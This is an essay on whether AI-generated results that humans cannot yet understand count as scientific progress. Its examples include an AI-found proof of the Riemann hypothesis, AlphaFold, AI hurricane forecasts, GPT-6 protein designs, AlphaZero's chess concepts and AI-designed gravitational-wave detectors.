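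An earlier paper about the same zeros, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, proves that at least two thirds of them lie on the line that Riemann specified. The previous comparable record was five twelfths. According to the paper's introduction, Alpöge and Ralph Furman worked out the argument again independently, put it in context, and take responsibility for communicating it. People therefore also understand this result, in Heidari and Mohseni's sense, even though Claude, an AI system, found it and is named as the paper's author.

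### What mathematicians want from a proof

On 11 September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies are harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

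Their argument helps explain why people cared about these problems for so long. Until recently, solving a famous problem took ideas that a human could think of and others could then learn. Williams quotes Tao as saying in a March interview that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. An AI system that can manage millions of lines of argument might find a solution without providing either, or provide them in a form nobody can recognise. The number of solved problems would then be a much weaker measure of how well people understand mathematics.

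McBurnett quotes a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer in which Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for digesting proofs. He especially valued finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians had needed such work long before AI. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete 500-page proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same theorem in six pages.

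The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which an interdisciplinary group drew up in June 2026, focuses more on conduct. It asks people who use AI in mathematics to follow the principles of open science and to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Heidari and Mohseni think it bases these norms on the value of understanding. One could also support much of it for other reasons, such as fairness to the mathematicians whose work AI systems learn from.

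De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than either declaration and question whether mathematicians should be satisfied with formal proofs of this kind. They point out that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, so that a mathematician could in principle check one without relying on anyone else, whereas with Claude's proof everybody has to trust the checkers.

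One person could read the original 17 million lines only in principle. At a minute a line and 2,000 hours a year, it would take about 140 years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one proof checker took less than 28 minutes. A person reading at the same pace could finish the compact edition in about eight months. But one line of Lean can call an automated routine that performs many steps, and a reader who surveyed every step, as Tymoczko wanted, might still lack the understanding Thurston wanted of why the theorem is true.

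Mathematicians also relied on trust before they had computers. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and hardly anyone could claim to have checked all of it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians trust one another in practice, so their stronger objection is that Claude's proof gives people few ideas to share. Rubinstein's guide may already be starting to change that.

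### Building on a theorem nobody can explain

The best argument on the other side is that a theorem counts as progress as soon as it is settled, because people can use it without understanding its proof. Williams mentions that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. All of those conclusions became unconditional on the same day.

Some results that assume the Riemann hypothesis are very precise. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is off by less than (√*x* ln *x*)/(8π) for any *x* of at least 2,657. For primes of up to 100 digits, the formula gives about 4.4 × 10⁹⁷, with an error of less than 10⁵¹. Nobody could ever count those primes, but if the hypothesis is true, we know how many there are to about 46 significant digits.

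The more general hypothesis also has practical uses. *Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality* (Gary Miller, 1976) describes a quick test for whether a number is prime, which is always correct if the general hypothesis holds. Eric Bach later proved a bound, under the same assumption, that limits the test to at most about 106,000 short calculations for a 100-digit number. The Lean proof covers the version of the hypothesis that the test requires, so programmers can now rely on the test completely.

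Chu (2026), in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, is much less impressed. Writing on the day of the announcement, Chu said that mathematicians were in some sense where they had been the day before, when many of them were confident of the hypothesis but didn't know how to prove it. This is harder to maintain now that later work has taught people a good deal about how the proof goes. Even on the first day, knowing Schoenfeld's bound was different from assuming it. Still, Chu is right that the proof hardly changed what mathematicians could do with the hypothesis, because they had been deriving consequences from it for decades before it was proved.

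A critic could also say that building on a theorem shows only that the theorem promoted progress. This objection works for later discoveries, but less well for conclusions that people had already derived by assuming the theorem was true. Those conclusions became known as soon as the theorem did, without further research. If knowing them is progress, the proof constituted progress as soon as people had good reason to accept it.

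Using a theorem is different from using the ideas in its proof, and mathematicians usually hope to do both. Alpöge and Claude developed a new argument from OpenAI's October result rather than only citing it. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that if people get only the theorems, they may stop developing the field altogether. If AI answered most of an area's famous questions without leaving ideas that people can use, the area might attract no students despite its many solid results.

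### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ about how much progress the proof brought when it arrived, and about how much an explanation would add.

| Account | The proof before anyone explains it | A full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Truthlikeness | Little, if mathematicians had already accepted the hypothesis | More, if it answers questions that were still open |
| Knowledge | A great deal, once people had reason to trust the checks | Knowledge of why the hypothesis holds |
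| Problem-solving | A great deal, at least on Laudan's version | A solution to the further problem of why |
| Ability | Some, mostly in what people can prove with AI | Probably more, if the methods work elsewhere |
| Understanding | A little, through what the theorem reveals about the primes | Most of the progress |

On the truthlikeness account, the proof may count as little progress because, as Williams says, mathematicians had widely assumed the hypothesis for decades. The Jacobian counterexample counts as much more, because it disproved a conjecture that some mathematicians believed.

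On Laudan's account, the proof did more than answer a question from 1859. A theory that depends on an unsupported assumption has a conceptual problem, and hundreds of papers had this problem because they assumed the result before it was proved. The proof removed the problem from all of them, and it would have done so just as well if it had been impossible to read.

The understanding account is the hardest to apply. The Lean code records exactly which earlier statements each step uses, so in one sense it is an unusually complete dependency model. But nobody can hold that model in mind, and much of it reflects one route to the theorem rather than what the theorem depends on, since the 76,000-line version reached the same conclusion without most of the original code.

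Dellsén requires only that public information enable people to understand more, and his definition doesn't specify how much work they can be expected to do. Rubinstein had written the first 164 pages of his guide by the day after the release, relying on the Lean code for steps he couldn't yet explain. If someone in his position counts as enabled, the proof was progress in understanding from the day it appeared, and his work merely made use of it. If people have to be able to understand a result without months of original research, most of the progress is still to come.

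Claude's two results about the zeros sharpen the disagreement. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of the relevant zeros lie on the line, so the weaker theorem's main claim, that at least two thirds of them do, is now redundant. On the knowledge account, the stronger theorem was therefore a much greater advance. On the understanding account, the weaker theorem might still be worth more for now, because people can explain why it is true. Ranking it higher seems wrong if we care about the zeros, but more plausible if we care about what mathematicians can learn from a proof.

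### Why other sciences are different

Among results that humans don't understand, the Riemann proof has one of the strongest claims to be progress. Lean can certify a theorem because a theorem is a claim about what follows from axioms. No program can certify a theory of ageing or the weather in this way, because such a theory is also a claim about the world. So someone could accept that the Riemann proof was immediate progress and still doubt that an incomprehensible scientific theory would be.

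In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had written the whole result in Lean. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the speeds in the equations become infinite. Lean can guarantee that this follows from the equations. But the equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water consists of molecules, so the theorem doesn't imply that water in a pipe could move infinitely fast. People have to do experiments to find out where the equations stop describing water.

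## Accurate predictions and working designs in the natural sciences

Judged against measurements, AI systems are now very good at predicting the shapes of proteins and the behaviour of hurricanes, and they are beginning to design new proteins that work. Nobody can fully explain any of these successes, but some are much better understood than others.

### Predicting a shape and explaining how it forms

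A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most of these chains fold into a particular shape within milliseconds to seconds. In *How Do Proteins Fold?*, Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) separate three questions: how the sequence of amino acids encodes the folding, what happens along the way, and whether we can predict the final shape from the sequence. They think AlphaFold has largely answered the last question but has done little to answer the other two.

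The main test of such predictions is a regular competition in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone of the chain was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best system had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, small molecules and one another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this matters because a protein's function generally depends on what it interacts with.

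The route to the final shape is hard to explain because a chain could take so many shapes. If each of 100 amino acids could sit in only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Cyrus Levinthal drew attention to this problem in the 1960s, and biologists concluded that folding can't be a random search through all the possible shapes.

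They still disagree about what happens instead. In the funnel model, a chain can start folding almost anywhere and take any of a huge number of routes that lead downhill in energy. In the foldon model, groups of about 20 to 30 amino acids fold one after another in a fixed order. Some experiments support the foldon model. Researchers replace some of a protein's hydrogen with a heavier form, let the protein fold in ordinary water, and stop the process at different times. The parts that fold first keep more of the heavy hydrogen because they are no longer exposed to the water. In the protein cytochrome c, the same parts always folded in the same order. But Bustamante and colleagues consider the dispute unresolved, and AlphaFold's predictions can't settle it because the protein ends up in the same shape under both models.

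Biologists can explain much more about how RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, folds than about how proteins do. RNA's units pair up according to simple rules, the pairs form local structures, and these then pack together. The packing hardly affects the local structures, so biologists can work out one stage at a time. In proteins, packing strongly affects the local structures, and nobody has found comparable rules after almost seven decades of work.

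In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) wrote that AlphaFold was still "a black box – an oracle". They relied on a test for intelligible theories that de Regt developed with Dennis Dieks, and also applied it to an imaginary material that makes the best batteries ever. Finding the material would bring no understanding unless chemists could use the principles behind it in other contexts, without a computer. But they allowed that AlphaFold might one day help people understand folding.

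Since then, researchers have found signs that AlphaFold 2 contains information about how proteins fold as well as their final shapes. When Chang and Perez ran it without the evolutionary relatives it normally compares, it passed through intermediate shapes that agreed with experiments on folding. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) weakened and slightly blurred the network's weights. As the changes reached further into the network, the predicted shape of ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, unfolded in the order that decades of experiments had established. Random changes of the same size produced only broken chains.

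This is far from an explanation. Mehta makes no claim about the order in which ubiquitin folds over time. The method also failed to find the second shape of KaiB, a protein that switches between two. Mehta could recognise the order as correct only because experimenters had already studied ubiquitin, and someone would still have to do the experiments for a protein that no one had studied.

*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) claims that AlphaFold 2 is already a "better-reduced" description of folding than our best physical theories. Once trained, it needs far fewer calculations to predict a protein's shape than a simulation of the protein's physics does. The network therefore contains a very good shortcut to the final shape, but it doesn't show how the protein folds into that shape, and nobody can reason from its 93 million weights as a physicist reasons from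 an equation.

### Forecasting hurricanes

People already understood much more about hurricanes when AI arrived. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), published in August alongside a paper in Nature, described a neural network that forecasts a storm's path, strength and wind extent up to 15 days ahead. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. A forecast takes less than a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible versions of the same storm and see which outcomes are likely.

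Google DeepMind tested the network on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would previously have taken about a decade. Its three-day forecasts typically placed a storm within about 100 kilometres of its true position. TechSpot reported preliminary figures for the 2025 season, in which Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American global model, which simulates the atmosphere from physical equations. TechSpot also quotes a post from the end of October 2025 in which the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy called Google DeepMind's model the leading one of the season for both path and strength.

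Nobody can follow the network's calculation, but meteorologists know the main causes of what it predicts. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and heat from warm sea water powers it. If the network forecasts that a storm will turn north, a forecaster can often look at the surrounding winds and see why. A few days later, anyone can check the forecast against the storm's actual path.

Scientists are puzzled that Google DeepMind's network can forecast a storm's strength so accurately from coarse data. Strength depends on processes close to the storm's core, so forecasters had thought that predicting it required very fine detail. The network uses data only for squares 28 kilometres wide. The eye of a hurricane is often 30 to 60 kilometres across, so it may cover just a few squares. A smaller version of the network also performs well with squares 111 kilometres wide, which could contain the whole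 eye. Google DeepMind calls the reason for this accuracy an open research question.

The puzzle is partly about hurricanes themselves, because coarse data apparently contain more information about a storm's strength than most researchers had expected. Perhaps large-scale conditions largely determine what happens near the core. Or the network may be filling in the missing detail from similar past storms, in which case it might do worse with an unusual one. Meteorologists can investigate both possibilities, and they might not have thought to do so without the network.

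### Designing new proteins

Unlike a forecast, which concerns something that will happen anyway, a design proposes something new, so the most direct way to check it is to make it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose AI models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. One task was to design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. Drug developers want minibinders because these proteins might block a molecule that contributes to a disease.

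OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs and tested them against five human proteins. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of the designs, or 10.9%, showed evidence of binding. Success varied widely between targets, with 18 designs binding the protein IL-17A and only one binding TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

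Specialised models still supplied the amino acid sequences for the shapes GPT-6.2 designed, and helped choose which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the result with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised system, although some of the targets differed. The GPT-6 models did better at a narrower task, redesigning the binding loops of six small antibody fragments. Of 182 new versions, 128 bound their target.

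Unlike AlphaFold's predictions, these designs come with an explanation that people can read. For one of the five targets, GPT-6.2 first proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote code to look for shapes and amino acids that would support that contact. A biologist can compare the proposal with what is already known about binding, for example that the two surfaces must fit together and that opposite charges attract.

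However, about nine in ten designs failed, so a sensible proposal does not guarantee a working design. Even when a design works, it may work for a different reason from the one GPT-6.2 gave. A better test of the reasons would be whether a biologist could use them to predict which of the 322 designs would bind.

Krenn and colleagues distinguish three ways computers can contribute to understanding: they can reveal what people can't observe, inspire people's ideas, or understand something themselves. In 2022 the researchers had found no computer in science that did the last. GPT-6.2 is a more plausible candidate than AlphaFold because it can state a principle and try to apply it to a new protein. The low success rate doesn't rule out understanding, since human experts using earlier methods often had to test thousands of designs to find one that bound. But such a rate isn't strong evidence of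 understanding either, especially when specialised models helped pick the designs.

Onava's verification is also limited. As oaoage notes, a protein that binds its target may still bind other things, fall apart, have no useful effect in the body, or be unsafe. Biologists now have good reason to believe that 35 new proteins bind as intended, but they don't know whether any of them would make a good drug.

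### What each case leaves unexplained

All three systems are opaque, yet the accounts of progress don't treat them alike.

| Account | Protein shapes | Hurricane forecasts | Designed proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthlikeness | Accurate answers about a vast number of proteins | Smaller errors about each storm | A few new answers about which proteins bind |
| Knowledge | A large and lasting gain | A gain that mostly lasts a few days | A small gain, from direct tests |
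| Problem-solving | One old problem largely solved, others untouched | An old problem made less serious | A few new solutions to a problem that other systems could already solve |
| Ability | A very large gain | About a day's extra warning | A new way to design proteins, though not yet the most reliable |
| Understanding | Little about folding, more about what proteins do | Little added, but less was missing | Little so far, unless the stated reasons hold up |

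The first two cases differ sharply on the knowledge account. A protein's predicted shape can be useful for decades, but a forecast of a storm's position on Thursday is no use as a forecast by Friday, when anyone can look up where the storm went. If progress is the accumulation of knowledge, individual forecasts add very little, even when they save many lives. The lasting knowledge is that the network is reliable and that coarse data are enough. On the ability account, the network is progress as long as forecasters can use it.

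On the understanding account, whether AlphaFold brings progress depends on the topic. A biologist who can see the shape of an enzyme may understand why one drug fits into it and another doesn't. AlphaFold can therefore bring progress on what proteins do but very little on how they fold. Krenn and colleagues' description of it as an oracle is fair for folding, but it understates what people can explain once they have the shapes.

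Hurricane forecasts add less to understanding than AlphaFold does, but this matters less because meteorologists can already explain why storms turn. Without the forecasting network, they could still predict storms about as well as before, with roughly a day less warning. Biologists would lose a fast way to find a protein's shape if AlphaFold disappeared, and they can't explain how most chains fold even with it. This difference comes from what people already knew about storms and proteins, so looking inside the two networks would not reveal it.

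The designed proteins are somewhere in between, because biologists understand in general terms why proteins bind, but not well enough to predict which designs will work. If someone compared the 35 designs that bound with the 287 that didn't and found what distinguished them, the experiment would have promoted progress in understanding even if none of the proteins ever became a drug.

### Control without understanding

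In *After science* (2025), Evans and Duede argue that AI is causing "a curious inversion" in science, in which people's control over nature is beginning to outpace their understanding of it. In the past, they write, curiosity led people to seek understanding, and greater control often followed. They fear that if AI provides control directly, scientists will lose some of the curiosity that leads them to new questions.

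Hurricane forecasts aren't a very good example of control getting ahead of understanding, because they only help people get out of a hurricane's way, not control it. AlphaFold gives people no direct control either, though drug developers can use its predictions. The clearest example is a protein designed by GPT-6.2, which people can make and use without knowing why it works when most of the other designs don't. Even there, control isn't very far ahead of understanding if nine out of ten designs fail.

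The imbalance between understanding and control may also not be new. *Between understanding and control* (2023) traces both aims back to the sixth century BC and argues that societies have favoured one or the other at different times. This shows that science can survive a period in which control matters more. But people usually gained control slowly, through trial and error that also taught them what could go wrong. An AI system could give them a thousand working techniques in a year without that experience.

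*How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023) suggests that machine-only understanding might be acceptable for engineering, but not for basic science, whose goal is human understanding. A defender of the knowledge or ability account would reject that description of the goal. Engineers also have reasons to want explanations. According to *The Industrialization of Research*, people can use theories they understand to find errors, think of new hypotheses by analogy, and recognise when a theory stops working. A bridge engineer needs to recognise this at least as much as a physicist does.

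### Anaesthesia and lithium

Doctors have long used treatments without understanding how they work. In 1846 the dentist William Morton gave a patient ether before an operation in Boston, and the patient felt little pain. Surgeons in many countries soon adopted ether, although nobody knew how it worked. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the better a substance dissolves in olive oil, the stronger an anaesthetic it tends to be. Halothane, for example, is about 160 times as soluble in oil as nitrous oxide and about 140 times as potent.

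This rule let people predict how strong a new anaesthetic would be without knowing how it worked. It also suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes around nerve cells, and many researchers believed this for decades. Most now think that anaesthetics act mainly on proteins in those membranes, though the explanation is still incomplete. So an accurate rule encouraged a mistaken view of the cause, and an accurate neural network might do the same.

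Lithium shows more clearly what doctors need to understand. In 1949 the psychiatrist John Cade reported that it calmed patients with mania, and nobody yet has a complete explanation of why. The effective dose is not far below the toxic dose. In the late 1940s some Americans on low-salt diets seasoned their food with lithium chloride instead of table salt, and several died. The kidneys retain more lithium when the body is short of sodium, so their diets put them at particular risk of poisoning. Doctors today test patients' blood regularly and warn them about dehydration and low-salt diets. They have a good dependency model of how much lithium is in the blood, even though they can't fully explain what it does to mood.

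Heidari and Mohseni are right that doctors can use such treatments while researchers look for the explanation. If surgeons had refused to use ether until someone explained how it works, patients would have had operations without it for more than a century.

The history of anaesthesia is also some evidence against Evans and Duede's fear about curiosity, because researchers continued to look for the mechanism long after surgeons had drugs that worked. But many of them hoped that finding it would lead to better drugs. If an AI system could find better drugs directly, researchers would lose that reason to look, and whether anyone continued would depend much more on curiosity.

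The precedents don't show that people could do without understanding altogether. Doctors could use anaesthesia before they knew its mechanism because they understood much else, such as how a patient's breathing and pulse change as the dose increases, and because they had only a few unexplained drugs to deal with. Ten such drugs make 45 pairs, few enough for doctors to learn from experience which are dangerous. A thousand drugs would make 499,500 pairs. Someone who knows how the drugs work can often predict which pairs will cause trouble, but without that knowledge, doctors can only find out by testing them or waiting for patients to be harmed.

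Heidari and Mohseni therefore want researchers to first explain the results whose failure would do serious harm, or on which many other results depend. They admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding a new one. Explaining a harmless acne cream might never be worth the money, but explaining a drug that millions of people take alongside other drugs probably would be.

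All five accounts are compatible with this practical advice, but they can still differ on how much progress was made in 1846. On the ability account, surgeons made great progress as soon as they could operate on unconscious patients. On the understanding account, learning that pain during surgery depends on ether was a small gain, and the greater progress came when researchers began to discover why. The fact that surgeons were right to use ether can't settle this disagreement, because people on both sides already accept it.

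Saying that understanding can wait assumes that it will eventually come. Psychiatrists have waited more than 75 years for an explanation of how lithium works. If they never find one, lithium will still help patients as much as it does now, but psychiatrists may never be able to say why it helps some patients and not others.

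## Whether results can be understood later

Psychiatrists still cannot explain how lithium works, whereas Tao explained most of the Jacobian counterexample in about a day. For the understanding account, it matters which case is more typical. If people usually come to understand such results, a supporter of the account can say that the results promote progress, much as a good set of measurements does before anyone has interpreted it. The supporter would then often agree with supporters of the other accounts about what to fund, and disagree mainly about when the progress happened. If most results stay unexplained, the two sides will disagree as much as before.

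### Bakshi's objection

Bakshi argues that philosophers can't rely on the idea of promoting progress, because they have no stable way to say what promotes it. Bakshi starts with scientific methods and tools. Roughly eighty of the hundred most cited scientific papers are about methods, and the most cited describes a way to measure how much protein is in a solution. The physicist Frank Wilczek said the calculations that won him a Nobel Prize would have been "literally unthinkable" without Feynman diagrams, which physicists draw to work out how particles interact.

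Such tools are hard to count as progress under the main accounts. A method for solving equations is neither true nor false. Engineers already knew how to make the superconducting magnets that steer particles around the Large Hadron Collider, so making them added no knowledge. Defenders of these accounts therefore say that tools promote progress but are not progress themselves.

But many things promote progress. Robert E. Lee's defeat at Appomattox in 1865 helped bring peace, which left more money for education and research, which led to discoveries. Counting everything that promotes progress as scientific progress would include Lee's defeat, while excluding everything that merely promotes it would also exclude Feynman diagrams. Bird tries to distinguish such cases by saying that a new technique is directly connected with the goal of science, while a research grant is connected only indirectly.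 Bakshi replies that Bird hasn't explained "directly". If it means that the technique adds knowledge, then the technique is itself progress and doesn't merely promote it. Otherwise it seems to mean only that the technique helps in the right sort of way.

A better answer for results nobody understands is that people can come to understand them by studying them. When mathematicians study a proof, what they learn was in some sense already in it. This gives the understanding account a reason to credit an unexplained proof or design without also crediting Grant's victory over Lee at Appomattox, since nobody learned how particles interact by studying that battle. This answer doesn't rescue the distinction in every case, because physicists use their magnets rather than study them.

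Bakshi prefers to drop the distinction and measure progress from where science was rather than towards a goal. On this view, a runner who manages 15 miles one week and 17 the next has improved, whatever she is training for. An unexplained proof might likewise be progress simply because it left mathematicians better off than before. But running farther is an improvement only for someone who wants to run far, and a sprinter might not. Similarly, we can't say that the proof left mathematicians better off without saying what they lacked before, and the accounts disagree about that.

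### Microscope, muse and agent

How a computer's output leads to human understanding depends on the computer's role. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues described three such roles and illustrated them with stories they had collected from scientists.

A computer can serve as a *computational microscope* that reveals what experiments can't yet show. For example, simulations of the coronavirus showed that the sugars on its spike protein behave differently when the spike is open than when it is closed. Biologists could then apply this finding without rerunning the whole simulation.

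In the second role, a *resource of inspiration*, the computer produces a surprising result that people then explain. Chemists computing how ammonia (NH₃) crystallises under high pressure expected its molecules to pack together densely, but the computer found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The chemists recognised this as ionisation, in which one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another, as in a reaction between an acid and a base. They can now expect ionisation in other materials under pressure.

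A computer in the third role, an *agent of understanding*, would do that last step itself, by generalising from what it found and applying the idea to new phenomena. In the first two roles, people have to do it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprises that AI has produced in science, concludes that experts are still needed to interpret the results.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

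Chess is a convenient test of whether people can later understand what an AI has found, because AI has played it better than people for decades. Carter writes in *The Legibility Problem* that in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in under four hours and then beat every rival. It learned without studying human games, so it might have found ideas that no player knew.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; later version in PNAS, 2025) searched for such ideas inside the network. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the numbers the network computes about a position, so a position could have more or less of the concept. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another network and that seemed to be missing from human play.

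Four top grandmasters took part in the test. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions with no explanation in words, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The last stage resembles de Regt's test for an intelligible theory, because the players had to recognise what an idea implied in a new position without running the program. But the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. All four players saw AlphaZero's moves, so there was no comparison group that only practised. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16. Schut and colleagues also describe at least one case in which the learning failed. And a grandmaster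 can choose the right move more often without being able to say why it is right.

We also learn little from the study about AlphaZero's most difficult ideas, because Schut and colleagues discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another network. There may be many such concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. From its early layers, they could tell with up to 85% accuracy whether a position had features that human players talk about, such as control of the centre. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to how well it plays, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, and 50% is no better than guessing. The network seems to use something like human concepts in its early layers and other concepts in its deeper ones.

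### Fifty new detectors

Physicists have tried to understand a collection of AI designs for detecting gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time from events such as colliding black holes. Existing detectors send laser light down two long arms and measure tiny differences in the returning light. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes Urania, a program that searches for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors.

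Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and other parts and adjusts their settings, up to 463 of them at once. With the right settings, parts effectively disappear, so the program can turn one layout into another by small steps. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. For comparison, the physicists took Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, and optimised its settings for each kind of signal. A new design could therefore win only by having a better layout. At least 50 did, in simulations. (The same paper also gives the number as 59.)

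The best design for studying neutron stars just after they merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. It could pick up the same event from 4.1 times as far away, so it would cover about 69 times (4.1³) the volume of space and should detect about 69 times as many events. Nobody has built this design, and the comparison leaves out some sources of noise, including heat in the mirrors.

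Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the program's early designs, which could extend over hundreds of kilometres, were "really not comprehensible by people". The physicists then limited the program to realistic parts and had it remove any that made no difference. They simplified three of the best designs further by hand and explained how each one works.

One of the three is for detecting exploding stars. It sends the light through a 17-metre gap between two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each, so the light can push them. The physicists suspected that this movement made the design so sensitive. To check, they simulated the same detector with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move. The comparison showed that the movement amplifies the signal about a thousand times and adds only a little noise. This is the sort of information a dependency model needs, and people can use it in other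 detectors.

Three out of 50 understates what the physicists learned. They also examined several other designs, and nearly all of those shared an unusual layout in which two weaker lasers feed the arms separately, instead of one strong laser whose light is split between them. Anyone who understands that layout understands part of many designs. Still, many of the program's tricks remain "completely alien" to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, think that understanding such designs will require new tools.

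To make the neutron-star design simple enough to explain, the physicists also accepted a version half as sensitive as the original. They can explain the simpler detector, but they may not understand what makes the original twice as sensitive. According to the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*, a newer system avoids some of the work of explaining designs by stating them as general rules, which researchers can examine and reuse.

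### A finding from inside a model

Sometimes the interesting information is inside the network, not in its output. In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported on a model built by its partner Prima Mente. The model could help identify people with Alzheimer's disease by analysing fragments of DNA from dead cells in the blood. Goodfire found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which scientists already used to look for cancer but had not reported as a sign of Alzheimer's. A much simpler program that used the lengths also worked on samples from a separate group of people.

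In this case, people examined how a model worked and learned something about a disease that they could not have learned from the model's diagnoses alone. But the finding mostly explains the model's answers, not why the fragments differ in length, and larger studies could still show that the pattern comes from something other than the disease. Even a supporter of the understanding account who gives the model no credit for its diagnoses can say that the model promoted progress, because biologists now have a particular question to investigate.

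### Thinking that one understands

These successes depend on people being able to tell when they have understood something. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that AI can make scientists believe they understand more than they do, and fear a period in which "we produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand something more deeply than they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing. In the illusion of objectivity, they think an AI tool has no point of view, although it has picked one up from its data and its developers.

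Later studies have tested parts of this. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish more, but as a group they study a range of topics about 5% narrower. Heidari and Mohseni point out that this finding concerns current tools, and that better ones might vary their assumptions by design. The analysis also doesn't test for the illusion, because it measures which topics scientists studied and not what they believed about them.

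In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and let them use AI. The participants scored about 3 points higher than people usually do, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Although misjudging a score is different from misjudging how well one can explain something, the result suggests that doing well with AI is a poor guide to what one has learned.

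The best protection against a false sense of understanding is to have people do something they could do only if they understood the result. The grandmasters had to find moves in new positions, and Krenn, Drori and Adhikari had to predict what would happen if the mirrors were heavier and then check. Reading an AI system's clear and confident explanation of a result doesn't test whether a scientist understands it.

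### Losing the ability to understand

People can understand a result later only if somebody still has the training. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning by asking 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library they had never used. The half who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Heidari and Mohseni note that the assistant also didn't save a significant amount of time.

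Scores depended on how the developers used the assistant. Those who repeatedly had it debug their code scored lowest, at about 24%, and those who handed over the whole task scored about 39%. Some who asked it to explain things did about as well as people working without it. The experiment was short and tested programmers learning one tool, not scientists over a career. It gives little reason to think that experts will forget what they know, but more reason to worry that students will never learn it.

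Laboratories may also train fewer students. *The Industrialization of Research* points out that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, an institution that wants results will spend its money on computers. It will publish more at first, but a generation later fewer people will be able to evaluate or correct what the systems produce. Much of the missing knowledge, such as a feel for when a result is trustworthy, was never written down. People will be able to explain an archived result fifty years later only if scientists have kept passing on the necessary skills in the meantime.

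### Results that pile up

Even a well-trained community may fall behind. Suppose that AI systems produce 1,000 verified results this year and that people explain 500 of them. If the number of new results doubles every year while the number people can explain grows by 20% a year, after five years people will have explained about 3,700 of 31,000 results, or 12%. Most of the rest could still be understandable. Carter worries that such discoveries will be lost among more output than any institution can read, and that human scientists will spend their time recovering them.

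More results can slow understanding. Heidari and Mohseni cite research showing that it is harder for new ideas to get attention when a field publishes more papers. A mathematician faced with 700 new theorems may reasonably not read any of them closely.

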